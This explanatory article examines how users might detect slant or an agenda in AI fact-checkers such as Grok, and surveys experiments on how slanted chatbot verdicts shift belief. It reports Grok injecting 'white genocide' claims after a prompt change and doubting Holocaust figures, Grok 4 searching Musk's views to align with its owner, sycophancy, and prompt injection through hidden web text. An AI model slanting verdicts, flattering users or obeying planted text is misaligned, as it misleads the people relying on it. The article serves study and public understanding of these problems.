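# How users could tell whether their AI fact-checker has an agenda

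## What would it mean for an AI fact-checker to have an agenda?

Users of X (formerly Twitter) who doubt a post can reply to it, tag the chatbot Grok and ask "is this true?" Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, then replies publicly, often in fewer than 450 characters, according to PolitiFact. People also ask ChatGPT, Gemini and other assistants similar questions in private. Any assistant used this way is an AI fact-checker, even if its makers didn't build it for that, and its verdict is its judgement of whether the claim is true, false or unverifiable.

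Asking a chatbot to check a claim has become ordinary. Indicator reports that Grok receives several such requests every minute, and in *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted about 1.7 million of them on X during part of 2025. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults, 24% said they used chatbots to fact-check something they had seen online or heard from someone, while 56% said they never used them for politics. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which covers many more countries, puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. About a third of those users ask the chatbot how reliable a news source is. 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users, so a slanted verdict would mostly reach people who are more inclined than others to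 believe it.

### One wrong answer, four explanations

Suppose a mayor from party A correctly says that burglaries fell by a tenth last year. A user asks an assistant whether the claim is true, and the assistant says it's false. What has gone wrong?

The assistant may simply have made a random error and used the wrong year's table. Errors like this are common and often absurd. DW's *Fact check* (2025) describes one that favoured no political side, in which Grok announced that police were investigating a basketball player for vandalising houses with bricks. Grok had misread fans' jokes that he was "throwing bricks", which is slang for missing shots.

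The mistake could also be part of a slant, which is a repeated tilt in verdicts, framing, omissions or sources that favours one side, whatever its cause. A single error can't establish a slant. In July 2024, within hours of Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race, Grok produced false headlines claiming that Kamala Harris could not appear on the ballot in several states, and Minnesota's secretary of state later wrote Musk a public letter about it. The error hurt one party, so a Democrat who saw it could understandably suspect it was deliberate, but confusion about filing deadlines explains it just as well. Only a series of similar cases, including some with Republican candidates, could show which explanation is right.

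Or the user may have asked, "The mayor is lying about burglaries again, right?" Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give the answer it infers the user wants. *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, tests for it by presenting false claims with varying degrees of confidence, from "Is it true that..." to "We all know that...". The resulting bias depends on who is asking, so two neighbours with opposite politics can each get a verdict that favours their own side. Sycophancy is hard for a user to spot if they always write from the same side, because the checker leans steadily one way, just as it would if it had a fixed slant. Since it leans towards them, they also have little reason to complain.

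An agenda is a slant that someone intended, or that the system was instructed or trained to pursue. Calling a slant an agenda is a claim about its cause. Even many lopsided verdicts can't prove that claim without evidence of what people intended or how the system was instructed or trained.

### Two checkers with the same accuracy

How often a fact-checker is right is close to useless for detecting slant, though it is the obvious way to judge one. For example, two checkers might each assess the same 200 true claims, 100 favouring side A and 100 favouring side B.

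| | A's true claims rejected | B's true claims rejected | Accuracy on true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even checker | 15 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 85% |
| Slanted checker | 30 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 85% |

A checker's false rejection rate is the share of true claims it calls false. Let *a* be this rate for side A's claims and *b* the rate for side B's. If each side supplies half the true claims, the checker's accuracy on them is 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2. A published accuracy of 85% on true claims therefore means the two rates add up to 30 percentage points, but their difference, which is the slant, could be anywhere from 30 points against A to 30 points against B.

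A user's impression of the slanted checker depends on which claims they check. Someone who checks only B's claims finds that it never rejects a true one, and would sensibly prefer it to the even checker. Someone who checks only A's claims finds it wrong nearly a third of the time and may put this down to poor quality. Neither has compared how it treats the two sides. Even a user who checks claims from both sides can be misled by a small sample. Given ten true claims from side B, the even checker will accept all ten about one time in five, which makes its record on B look the same as the slanted checker's.

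The example also assumes that the user knows which claims are true, when real users ask because they don't know. It leaves out half the problem, since a checker can treat both sides' true claims evenly and still accept more of one side's false ones. A gap between the two rates doesn't show what caused it. If A's true claims happen to be newer or more obscure, a checker designed with no political leaning will reject more of them. This is still a slant, because the effect on A is the same, but it would be a mistake to infer that anybody intended it.

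### Where a slant gets in

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, pointed out in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that this text starts as unfiltered material from the internet. If it repeats one side's account of a dispute far more often than the other's, the model can favor that account by default. Tommaso Canetta of the Italian fact-checking project Pagella Politica spoke to DW about a model's "diet". In Canetta's view, Russian propaganda has already polluted that diet, and in Grok's case a politically committed owner could control it. The remark about Grok was a warning, and Canetta offered no evidence of what xAI had trained on. A slant from training data is hard for users to spot because there is no citation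 to follow and no odd phrase to notice, and the slant tends to persist when they reword the question.

After this stage, developers usually have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model towards the ones they prefer. The model can learn to hedge on one side's claims and state the other's flatly if raters find the first side's claims distasteful, or if written guidelines treat its vocabulary as loaded. People also like to hear that they are right, which is one reason the same process produces sycophancy. The bias shows up as caveats and refusals concentrated on one side's claims. A user would need to compare many answers to notice this, and even then could not tell the raters' influence from that of the original text.

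An operator can introduce an agenda much faster through the system prompt, the standing instructions that it gives a model and that users usually don't see. It can rewrite the prompt in minutes, and the new wording applies to every answer from then on. The likely signs are a sudden change that is the same for all users, and perhaps a theme that appears where nobody asked about it. Grok was a very clear example in May 2025.

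#### May 2025: the unprompted replies

On 14 May, Grok began responding to unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed. The Star's *Why was Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok preoccupied* (2025) reports that the questions concerned video games, baseball and the return of the HBO name. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) describes a user who had posted a photograph of a grassy landscape and asked where it was. IET's *Musk's AI chatbot Grok injects 'white genocide' into unrelated queries on X* reports an ordinary fact-check request, in which someone asked "is this true" about a New York Magazine post on romances among the actors of the *Pitch Perfect* films, and Grok's answer opened with white genocide.

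Users noticed because the replies made no sense in context. Grok answers publicly on X, so they could also see the replies other people got. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* recounts that Aric Toler, an investigative journalist at The New York Times, read through the bot's reply page and found the same subject repeatedly, and that he and others shared screenshots. Another clue was an older reply from March, in which Grok said that "no trustworthy sources" backed Musk's claim, according to Newser's *Musk's Chatbot Is Acting Up*.

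People noticed the change because it was clumsy: the replies also appeared under questions that had nothing to do with South Africa. They were coherent and cited farm murder statistics. If they had appeared only under questions about South Africa, each would have looked like a relevant and fairly well-informed answer, and a user who didn't remember the March reply would have seen no sign of a change.

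Some users asked Grok what had happened, which turned out to be a poor method. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) takes its headline from a reply that blamed instructions from the company. CNN collected other replies, including one that denied any such instruction and another that traced the statements to "specific user-provided facts". A third, responding to CNN's own question, blamed a failure to move off "incorrect topics". The reply about instructions came closest to what xAI later said, but nobody reading the thread that day could have known which to believe. A model generates explanations of its own workings the same way it generates any other text.

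xAI's statement said that an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy, and that the change had got round the usual code review. The company promised tighter review, a monitoring team on duty around the clock, and publication of its system prompts. It did not name the person responsible or show the altered text, as VentureBeat complained. If the statement is right, this was an agenda in the full sense: somebody wanted Grok to push a line and wrote an instruction to that effect. Whose agenda it was, and whether it went beyond one employee, remains unknown.

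Prompts can also tilt answers in ways that their wording doesn't suggest. In early July, after Grok had produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler", xAI removed a directive from the prompt, apparently a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. The line didn't mention any party or group of people. Hall told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts", but that the changes still seemed to have encouraged toxic output.

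#### July 2025: the searches for Musk's opinion

Many assistants now search for documents and base their answers on what they find. This step, called retrieval, can also introduce a slant, because the choice of search terms and sources determines much of the verdict. If the assistant displays its searches, users can inspect this kind of slant more fully than any other.

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July 2025. Within two days users on X were passing round examples in which it looked up Musk's views before it gave an opinion. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes paying for an account and reproducing the behaviour at the first attempt. Willison asked which side Grok supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict and demanded a one-word answer. The visible log showed a web search for Musk's stance, then a search of X restricted to posts from Musk's account, and then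 the answer, "Israel". By the time it ended up in The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025), the story had surprised some experts too.

Willison checked whether Grok had been instructed to consult its owner. Grok would repeat its system prompt on request, and the text did not mention Musk. It called for sources that represented all parties on controversial questions. Small changes in the test also gave very different results. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", Grok ran several searches and returned a long comparison of the arguments on each side, with no one-word answer.

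Willison guessed that Grok had learned in training that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so a request for "your" opinion led it to search for the owner's. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, explained it slightly differently in the Arizona Daily Star, saying that the model was treating the question as if xAI or Musk were asking it. xAI's account, on 15 July, was close to Willison's. It said that when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI and looked for what xAI or Musk had said, in order "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis instead. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025), xAI had already used the prompt two days earlier to disown the behaviour and promise "a fix to the underlying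 model", which attributes the behaviour to the model rather than its instructions.

On the best available evidence, no one ordered this tilt towards one man's politics. I would not be surprised if most people who saw the search log concluded that someone had, and the log alone gave them fair grounds. But the case is limited as evidence about fact-checking, because in all the known examples users asked Grok for its opinion, which is different from asking whether a post is true.

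#### Planted text and things left out

An AI fact-checker that searches the web can pick up text that somebody planted there to influence it. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, added a line to a personal website asking Bing to mention that Riedl was a time travel expert, and Microsoft's Copilot did. *When LLMs Learn to Lie*, in Communications of the ACM, describes this case and more serious ones, and explains that white text on a white background reaches a model even though human visitors can't see it. The agenda in such a case belongs to an outsider, and the developer may know as little about it as the user. If a cited page doesn't seem to contain what the answer took from it, that is weak evidence of hidden text, since ordinary misquotation looks the same. Web content can also mislead a model without anyone planning it. According to an xAI statement reproduced by Willison,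 the "MechaHitler" name resurfaced in July because Grok 4 searched online for its own surname and found a viral meme.

Finally, an agenda can influence what the assistant chooses to mention. In the earlier example of the mayor and the burglaries, an assistant could answer "true, though burglaries fell everywhere that year" for a mayor from party A and plain "true" for one from party B, whose city followed the same national trend. Both answers are accurate, but adding the caveat for only one mayor is slanted, and a reader who sees only one answer has no way to notice. Users complained of a similar problem in early 2025, when Grok appeared to play down criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

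### Intention, tone and accuracy

Intention is an unreliable test for an agenda, even when someone states it openly. Musk has presented Grok as an alternative to chatbots that lean left. If those chatbots do lean left, a developer who pushes the other way might make a more balanced checker or might overshoot. The change is deliberate in both cases, so users can only tell whether it produced a slant by examining the checker's verdicts.

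Tone is an even worse guide. Grok's reply under the landscape photograph noted that high crime rates affect all races and disclaimed any support for violence, but it also called distrust of "mainstream denials" warranted. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* reports that Grok soon afterwards questioned the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, on the ground that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". This wrongly cast doubt on one of the best-documented facts of the twentieth century, in language that would sound careful out of context. xAI blamed it on the same unauthorised change.

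An accurate checker can also look partisan. Suppose sides A and B each make 100 claims, and 40 of A's are false compared with 20 of B's. A perfect checker would give A twice as many "false" verdicts, and A's supporters would call it biased. A checker that gave each side 30 "false" verdicts would look fairer, but it would be slanted towards A, because it would have to pass at least ten of A's false claims and reject at least ten of B's true ones.

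## How much do AI fact-checks change what people believe?

A slanted fact-checker does little damage if people ignore its verdicts, and one early experiment suggested that AI verdicts didn't help people much overall. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real headlines about US politics. Half the headlines were true and half were false, with an even split between those favouring Democrats and those favouring Republicans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines, while other groups also saw ChatGPT's answer to the researchers' question about whether each story was likely to be true.

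The replies came from ChatGPT 3.5, which had no access to web search. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false (90%). It called three of the 20 true headlines true and four false, and was unsure about the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, counts "unsure" as a wrong answer and puts the model's overall accuracy at 52%, about the same as chance.

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment as the share of true headlines that a participant believed minus the share of false ones. It was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who had to read ChatGPT's replies than in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fact-checks written by a person raised discernment by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in the true headlines. The comparison somewhat favors the human checks, because each one began by stating plainly that the claim was true or false,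 whereas ChatGPT hedged on most of the true headlines.

Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by about 9 points. Weighted by the number of headlines involved, those six replies account for roughly 3.5 points of the average 4.5-point loss in discernment. The other 34 replies, including all 18 correct detections of false headlines, did not offset that loss.

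### Fact-checkers with a political side

A model from early 2023 is a poor guide to current assistants. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) ran two experiments with 705 Americans, using politically slanted versions of GPT-5.1 with live web search. They restricted a left bot to searching left-leaning news outlets and instructed it in the system prompt to reflect a left-leaning ideology. They gave a right bot the equivalent restrictions and instructions. Both bots had to open with a verdict of True, False or Unverifiable, cite at least three of their permitted outlets and, where possible, add a fact-checking site such as Snopes.

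The researchers did not tell participants that the bots were liberal or conservative, but gave them plenty of clues. The tutorial listed example outlets, including The Guardian and Mother Jones for one bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. Each citation had a coloured badge, blue for a left-leaning source and red for a right-leaning one. Most participants worked out which way each bot leaned.

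In the first study, 412 people rated how much they trusted eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. They then asked one bot about four and the other bot about the remaining four, and rated each headline again. In the second study, 293 people chose one bot and used it for all eight headlines. The table gives the average change in trust.

| Headline | Bot's verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
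|---|---|---|---|
| True | True (correct) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False (correct) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A correct verdict changed trust by most of a step on the scale, or slightly more than a step for true headlines in the second study. That is a large change for one short conversation, and users could see the bots' political leaning.

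### The effect of a wrong verdict

In the first study, the bot's wrong verdicts on true headlines reduced people's trust in those headlines about as much as its correct verdicts increased it. This suggests that people couldn't tell from the bot's reply whether it was right.

These nearly symmetric effects let us estimate how a bot's errors change trust in true headlines. Suppose a bot correctly confirms a share *p* of the true headlines it checks and calls the rest false. With the first study's figures, the average change in trust is 0.93*p* − 0.96(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is about 0.51. A bot that wrongly rejected about half of all true headlines would leave average trust in them unchanged. The actual bots labelled between 80% and 91% of true headlines correctly.

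The same figures can be used to estimate what a slant could do. Of the two imaginary checkers from the previous section, the even one gets 15% of each side's true claims wrong, and would raise trust in either side's true claims by about 0.65 points on average. The slanted one gets 30% of side A's true claims wrong and none of side B's, so it would raise trust in A's by only 0.36 points and in B's by 0.93. The average across all the true claims is still 0.65, so the two checkers would look equally helpful in a study that reported only the average.

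This calculation assumes that a wrong verdict has the same effect on any true claim, which the experiments can't establish. The wrong verdicts were the bots' own mistakes, probably made on harder headlines. Nobody rated the headlines twice without using a bot, so some of the change could also come from rating them a second time.

Researchers have avoided the first problem by choosing which way the AI errs. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), deliberately misleading AI explanations made people 14 percentage points less accurate about news headlines. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. An ordinary version of GPT-4o raised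 belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. The chatbots were trying to persuade people rather than fact-check claims, but the results support the view that people follow a fluent argument whether or not it is right.

Costello and colleagues also found that a second conversation, in which the chatbot corrected its false claims, more than reversed the increase in belief. This suggests the harm need not last for people who get a correction, but someone given a wrong verdict by a fact-checker usually has no reason to ask for one. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, its arguments for the conspiracy theories still raised belief by about 4.6 points. It could do this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

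In He and colleagues' results, wrong verdicts changed trust in false headlines less than correct verdicts did, a gap that true headlines did not show. Calling a false headline true raised trust in it by roughly a third to a half as much as calling it false lowered trust. If that holds more widely, a slanted checker would gain more by rejecting one side's true claims than by approving the other side's false ones.

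A fact-checker that tended to reject true claims would have plenty to reject. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, collected posts that X users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. That figure depends on Grok's own judgement, though a Perplexity model agreed with 84% of its true verdicts in a sample. Other corrections on X would rarely expose a false rejection. Community Notes, X's system of user-written notes, displays notes that call a post misleading but never ones that confirm it is accurate, so no note can appear under a true post to defend it if Grok wrongly rejects it.

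A checker may be able to lower trust in a true claim without calling it false. In the first study, "unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points, about two-thirds as much as a wrong "false" did, but in the second it slightly raised trust in them. DeVerna and colleagues found that ChatGPT's uncertainty made people more likely to believe false headlines, whereas He and colleagues found that uncertainty lowered trust in them. The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT's uncertain replies often began by describing the story as possible. GPT-5.1 gave a blunt label after a web search, which readers could take as a sign that there was no evidence to find.

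### Political distance and the choice of bot

People showed only weak signs of resisting a bot from the other political side in a study by He and colleagues. They asked participants to place themselves and each bot on a seven-point political scale, and used the gap to measure political distance. They also measured each participant's distance from each headline, using a separate group's ratings of which party the headline would help.

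The political distance people saw between themselves and the bot had no detectable effect on how much their trust in false headlines fell. For true headlines that the bot labelled correctly, this distance mattered in the first study only when the headline was also politically distant. For example, a conservative asking about a true story that helped Democrats would tend to gain less trust in it from a bot they saw as very liberal than from one they saw as moderate. If the headline suited their politics, people accepted confirmation from either bot.

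This is a poor defence against a slanted bot, because it limited trust in true but unwelcome news and had no detectable effect for false news. The result may also understate how much suspicion matters, since *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive about economic policy when people thought it was biased.

When participants could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning bot, 88.8% of liberals, 75.4% of moderates and 35.8% of conservatives chose the left-leaning one. The menu described the bots by their news outlets, so these choices may reflect the reputations of The Guardian and Breitbart as much as a wish for agreeable verdicts. Still, a liberal who chooses the left-leaning bot will mostly see a slant they are unlikely to object to.

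Both bots were right most of the time, partly because they had to consult fact-checking sites. The experiments therefore tested bots that used slanted sources and framing but gave mostly correct verdicts. A checker whose mistakes consistently hurt one side would be more dangerous, and the experiments did not test one.

### Why the studies disagree

Other research has found a larger political divide. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes two experiments by Guohou Shan, Sunil Wattal and Jason Thatcher, which will be published in the journal MIS Quarterly. The researchers showed 370 social media users in the US and UK posts about climate change, vaccines, immigration and taxes, based on news from 2020 and 2022. Some posts had a fact-check by an AI system, some had one by a human and some had none. They also varied the reputation of the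 post's source.

AI checks reduced belief in false news more than human checks did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both kinds and often gave more weight to the source's reputation. The university's headline overstates this result, because responding equally to AI and human checks doesn't mean ignoring AI checks. The size of the political divide is also uncertain, because the study split only 370 people by politics, type of check and source.

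Several larger studies found a smaller divide or even the opposite pattern:

- Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 people. Fact-checks improved discernment even when readers knew that AI was involved, and in some cases this knowledge made Republicans see less political bias in them.
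- Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, had 1,000 people rate political headlines. Ratings broadly followed ChatGPT's labels among liberals, moderates and conservatives alike, whereas labels from the news service Ground News were less persuasive to conservatives.
- Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, showed 1,450 Republicans posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump. AI labels reduced engagement with false posts more reliably than labels from independent fact-checkers.

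Model quality probably explains much of the gap between DeVerna and colleagues' result and the later, more positive ones. If each type of verdict had changed trust as much as it did in He and colleagues' first study, ChatGPT 3.5's verdicts on true headlines (15% correct, 20% wrong and 65% unsure) would have lowered trust by about 0.46 points on average. With the second study's figures, they would have raised it by less than 0.1. So even if the 2023 model's users were as easy to persuade as the 2026 participants, they would have gained little or nothing, because the model seldom gave a correct verdict on a true headline.

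Interactivity may matter too. DeVerna and colleagues' participants read a fixed reply, while those in He and colleagues' 2026 experiments could ask as many questions as they liked and look at the sources. The 2026 team suggests that interactivity, web search and more recent headlines all contributed to the difference, but they changed all three at once, so their results can't show how much each one contributed.

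A bare label gives people less information than a conversation does, so what they already think about AI can matter more. According to Penn State, an experiment led by Mengqi Liao found that people assumed AI checkers were objective and accurate but distrusted their lack of human judgement, and that these two views offset each other. The balance could easily differ between political groups or between 2020 and 2026.

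A checker's reputation for accuracy also affects how much prior beliefs matter. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) gave Americans a false claim that a fall in gun ownership had cut violent crime in Kentucky, followed by an automated correction. When the researchers described the checker as 67% accurate, supporters of gun control were more inclined than opponents to keep believing the claim. The difference was smaller when they described it as 97% accurate. A stated accuracy rate can therefore make people's responses less partisan, even though it doesn't measure the checker's slant.

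The studies also differ in whom they sampled and what they measured. Hegemann studied only Republicans, and measured whether they reacted to, commented on or reposted a post. All types of fact-check label combined cut engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. This is compatible with a larger change in belief, because people can engage with posts they think are false. Costello and colleagues also found different effects on belief and posting. Their chatbots changed belief about as much when arguing for a conspiracy theory as when arguing against it, but arguing against it had much more effect on what people were willing to post. The most consistent result is the effect on belief, which *@Grok Is This True?* supports with a survey experiment in which AI fact-checks had about as much effect as professional ones. Nearly all of these results come from the United States,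 so they are weak evidence about countries with more than two large parties or different attitudes to the press.

### What happens over longer use

Participants in the study by He and colleagues checked eight headlines in about 20 minutes and gave their new ratings straight away. A regular user might check hundreds of claims in a year. Short experiments can't show whether changes in belief last, or whether people trust a checker less after catching a few of its mistakes. Researchers also usually choose which claims people check in these experiments, and He and colleagues required everyone to use the bot.

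People behave differently when checking is optional. DeVerna and colleagues let one group choose whether to open ChatGPT's reply to each headline. About half the group opened nearly all the replies, and the rest opened only a few. Participants were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline if they had opened a reply that correctly called it false than if they had left the reply closed. The replies may not have caused this, since people may have opened them for stories they already believed. But the result suggests that some people open a fact-check hoping for confirmation and keep their opinion when they don't get it.

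*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people in the US and UK for a month. In three sessions, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed. But their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, mainly because they missed more of the fakes.

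That decline is weak evidence that people lose the ability to judge news for themselves. The study had no comparison group without the chatbot, and 28 of the 105 original participants dropped out. Accuracy at the start of each session, before participants used the chatbot, fell by a smaller amount that could be chance, so tiredness after a long conversation may explain part of the decline. The chatbot was also built to steer people towards the right answer. None of these experiments had people spend weeks using a checker that was usually right but made most of its mistakes against one party.

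## Do people notice a slanted assistant, and does noticing protect them?

Most participants in He and colleagues' study saw which way their bots leaned and changed their minds anyway, even though users who notice a slant can discount what an assistant tells them. That slant was easy to see, but Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) took care to conceal their bots' slant in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*.

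The researchers randomly gave 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. A hidden instruction in front of every message told the conservative version to respond as "a radical right US Republican", to avoid words such as "Republican" and "conservative", and not to speak in the first person. The liberal version had matching instructions. Participants knew only that they would be talking to AI language models.

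In one task, participants learned about two obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which requires counselling beforehand and makes divorce harder, and the Lacey Act of 1900, which penalises wildlife trafficking. They rated their support before and after a conversation of at least three messages. About four in five opened by asking what the topic was, as they might with a search engine.

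Democrats who used the conservative bot were more favourable to the conservative topics than Democrats who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal bot were less favourable to them than other Republicans. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative bot lowered support in both parties compared with the neutral bot. The liberal bot made no detectable difference on those topics, probably because the neutral bot had already raised support.

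In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing spare money among four services. They submitted a draft budget, asked the bot for advice and then chose their final figures. People whose bot favoured the other party still tended to move towards its priorities. Their average changes, in percentage points of the budget, were:

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
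| Democrats with the conservative bot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal bot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

### How many people noticed

After both tasks, the researchers asked whether the AI models had been "biased in any way". Among people with a slanted bot, 54% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". People could answer without saying which side the bot favoured, so anyone who got the direction wrong still counted as having noticed.

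The published totals imply that about 17 of the neutral bot's 111 users (15%) also called it biased. People were more than three times as likely to call a bot biased when it was, so an accusation was some evidence of bias. How far to trust one outside the experiment depends on how common slanted assistants are. Suppose 1,000 people each use a different assistant, and 100 of those assistants are slanted. At the experiment's rates, about 54 people would correctly call their assistant biased and about 138 would wrongly do so, which means nearly three-quarters of the accusations would be wrong.

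That estimate may overstate how well users notice slant, because these bots were instructed to answer as political radicals. A milder slant would presumably be harder to spot.

### Whether noticing helped

Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising the bias reduced its influence. When they added detection of the bias to their statistical models, the bots' estimated effects barely changed, and detection had no significant effect of its own in either task.

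This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the published models have a single detection term for both bots. The researchers scored a move to the left as negative and a move to the right as positive. Suppose noticing the slant halved a bot's influence, from one point to half a point. People who noticed would move by −0.5 instead of −1 with the liberal bot, and by +0.5 instead of +1 with the conservative bot. Noticing would add half a point in one group and subtract half a point in the other, so the two differences would roughly cancel out. A better test would estimate the effect of noticing separately for each bot.

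The study has other limitations. People who notice a bias may differ from those who don't, since researchers can't randomly assign noticing. Republicans who judged their bot correctly were about five years younger, on average, than those who judged it wrongly. Some people might also call a bot biased because they already disagreed with it, and that disagreement could affect how far their views moved. The researchers chose their sample size to detect the bots' overall effect, which left only about 25 people who noticed for each combination of party and slanted bot. They acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect a benefit from noticing. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and a current model could probably follow the same instructions more subtly.

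Fisher and colleagues suggest that knowing about AI gives some protection, but the evidence has the same weakness. Democrats who rated their knowledge of AI highly moved further left on the conservative topics, whichever bot they used. They may have resisted the conservative bot, but they may equally have been more receptive to the liberal one.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison randomly chose which participants to make suspicious, so their comparison did not depend on who would notice a slant unprompted. Each of the 2,144 American participants discussed an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with a ChatGPT model that tried to correct it. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest warning came with a photograph of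 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside a politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less. Suspicion therefore gave people some protection from persuasion, but most of the effect remained. The warned participants also wrote and argued more, so they were not ignoring the bot.

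In this experiment, though, the bot had instructions to be truthful and argued for the consensus among academic economists. The strongest warning reduced the share of people who completely gave up their misconception from 34% to 22%. Suspicion made people resist accurate corrections, and the result gives no evidence that they could tell which of the bot's arguments deserved suspicion.

### When warnings fail

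Warnings had no measurable benefit in a study of autocomplete. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, which Science Advances published in March 2026. The 2,582 participants wrote short essays on contested issues, some of them with an AI autocomplete tool that the researchers had set to favour one side.

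In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Those who saw suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that view on a five-point scale than people who wrote without help. Attitudes shifted even among the 30% or so of them who never accepted a suggestion. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a smaller effect.

In the second experiment, researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions, then weeks later had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the tool's side. Most people who saw the slanted suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the tool had influenced them. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift, as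 Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

The warnings about autocomplete may have failed because autocomplete inserts an argument into the user's own writing. People may then adjust their attitudes to match what they have written, or infer their views from it. Williams-Ceci considers both explanations possible, though the experiments weren't designed to distinguish between them. A fact-checker instead gives a separate answer that the user can dispute, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants did. The warning in that study also named an opposing party, which gave people a motive to argue. A warning about a fact-checker therefore seems more likely to remove part of the effect than none of it, but neither study tested verdicts on news claims.

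### Slant without a false sentence

The budget conversations help explain why so many people missed the bias. Fisher and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the persuasion techniques in each conversation and checked a sample of the labels by hand. The slanted and neutral bots mostly used the same techniques, including appeals to values and authority, repetition, and oversimplified descriptions of a policy's effects. The differences fell just short of statistical significance, so there may still be a small difference.

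The bots differed much more clearly in framing, or which aspects of the subject they brought up. The conservative bot talked about citizens' safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal bot talked about a more equitable society and support for vulnerable residents. A sensible adviser could say any of this to a mayor. Someone looking for manipulative language would have found about as much of it in the neutral bot's advice. Checking facts wouldn't have helped much either, because all three bots had instructions not to give exact figures, which left few facts to check.

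One Republican asked the conservative bot about multifamily zoning, which sets aside land for apartment buildings and similar housing. The participant thought it would help people who couldn't afford to buy a home. The bot agreed that it could give renters more options, then said that opponents worried about overcrowding, traffic and property values. When the participant suggested that expensive apartments might avoid these problems, the bot again partly agreed, then described what opponents said about them. The participant thanked the bot for raising points they hadn't considered, and went from agreeing with more multifamily zoning to strongly disagreeing.

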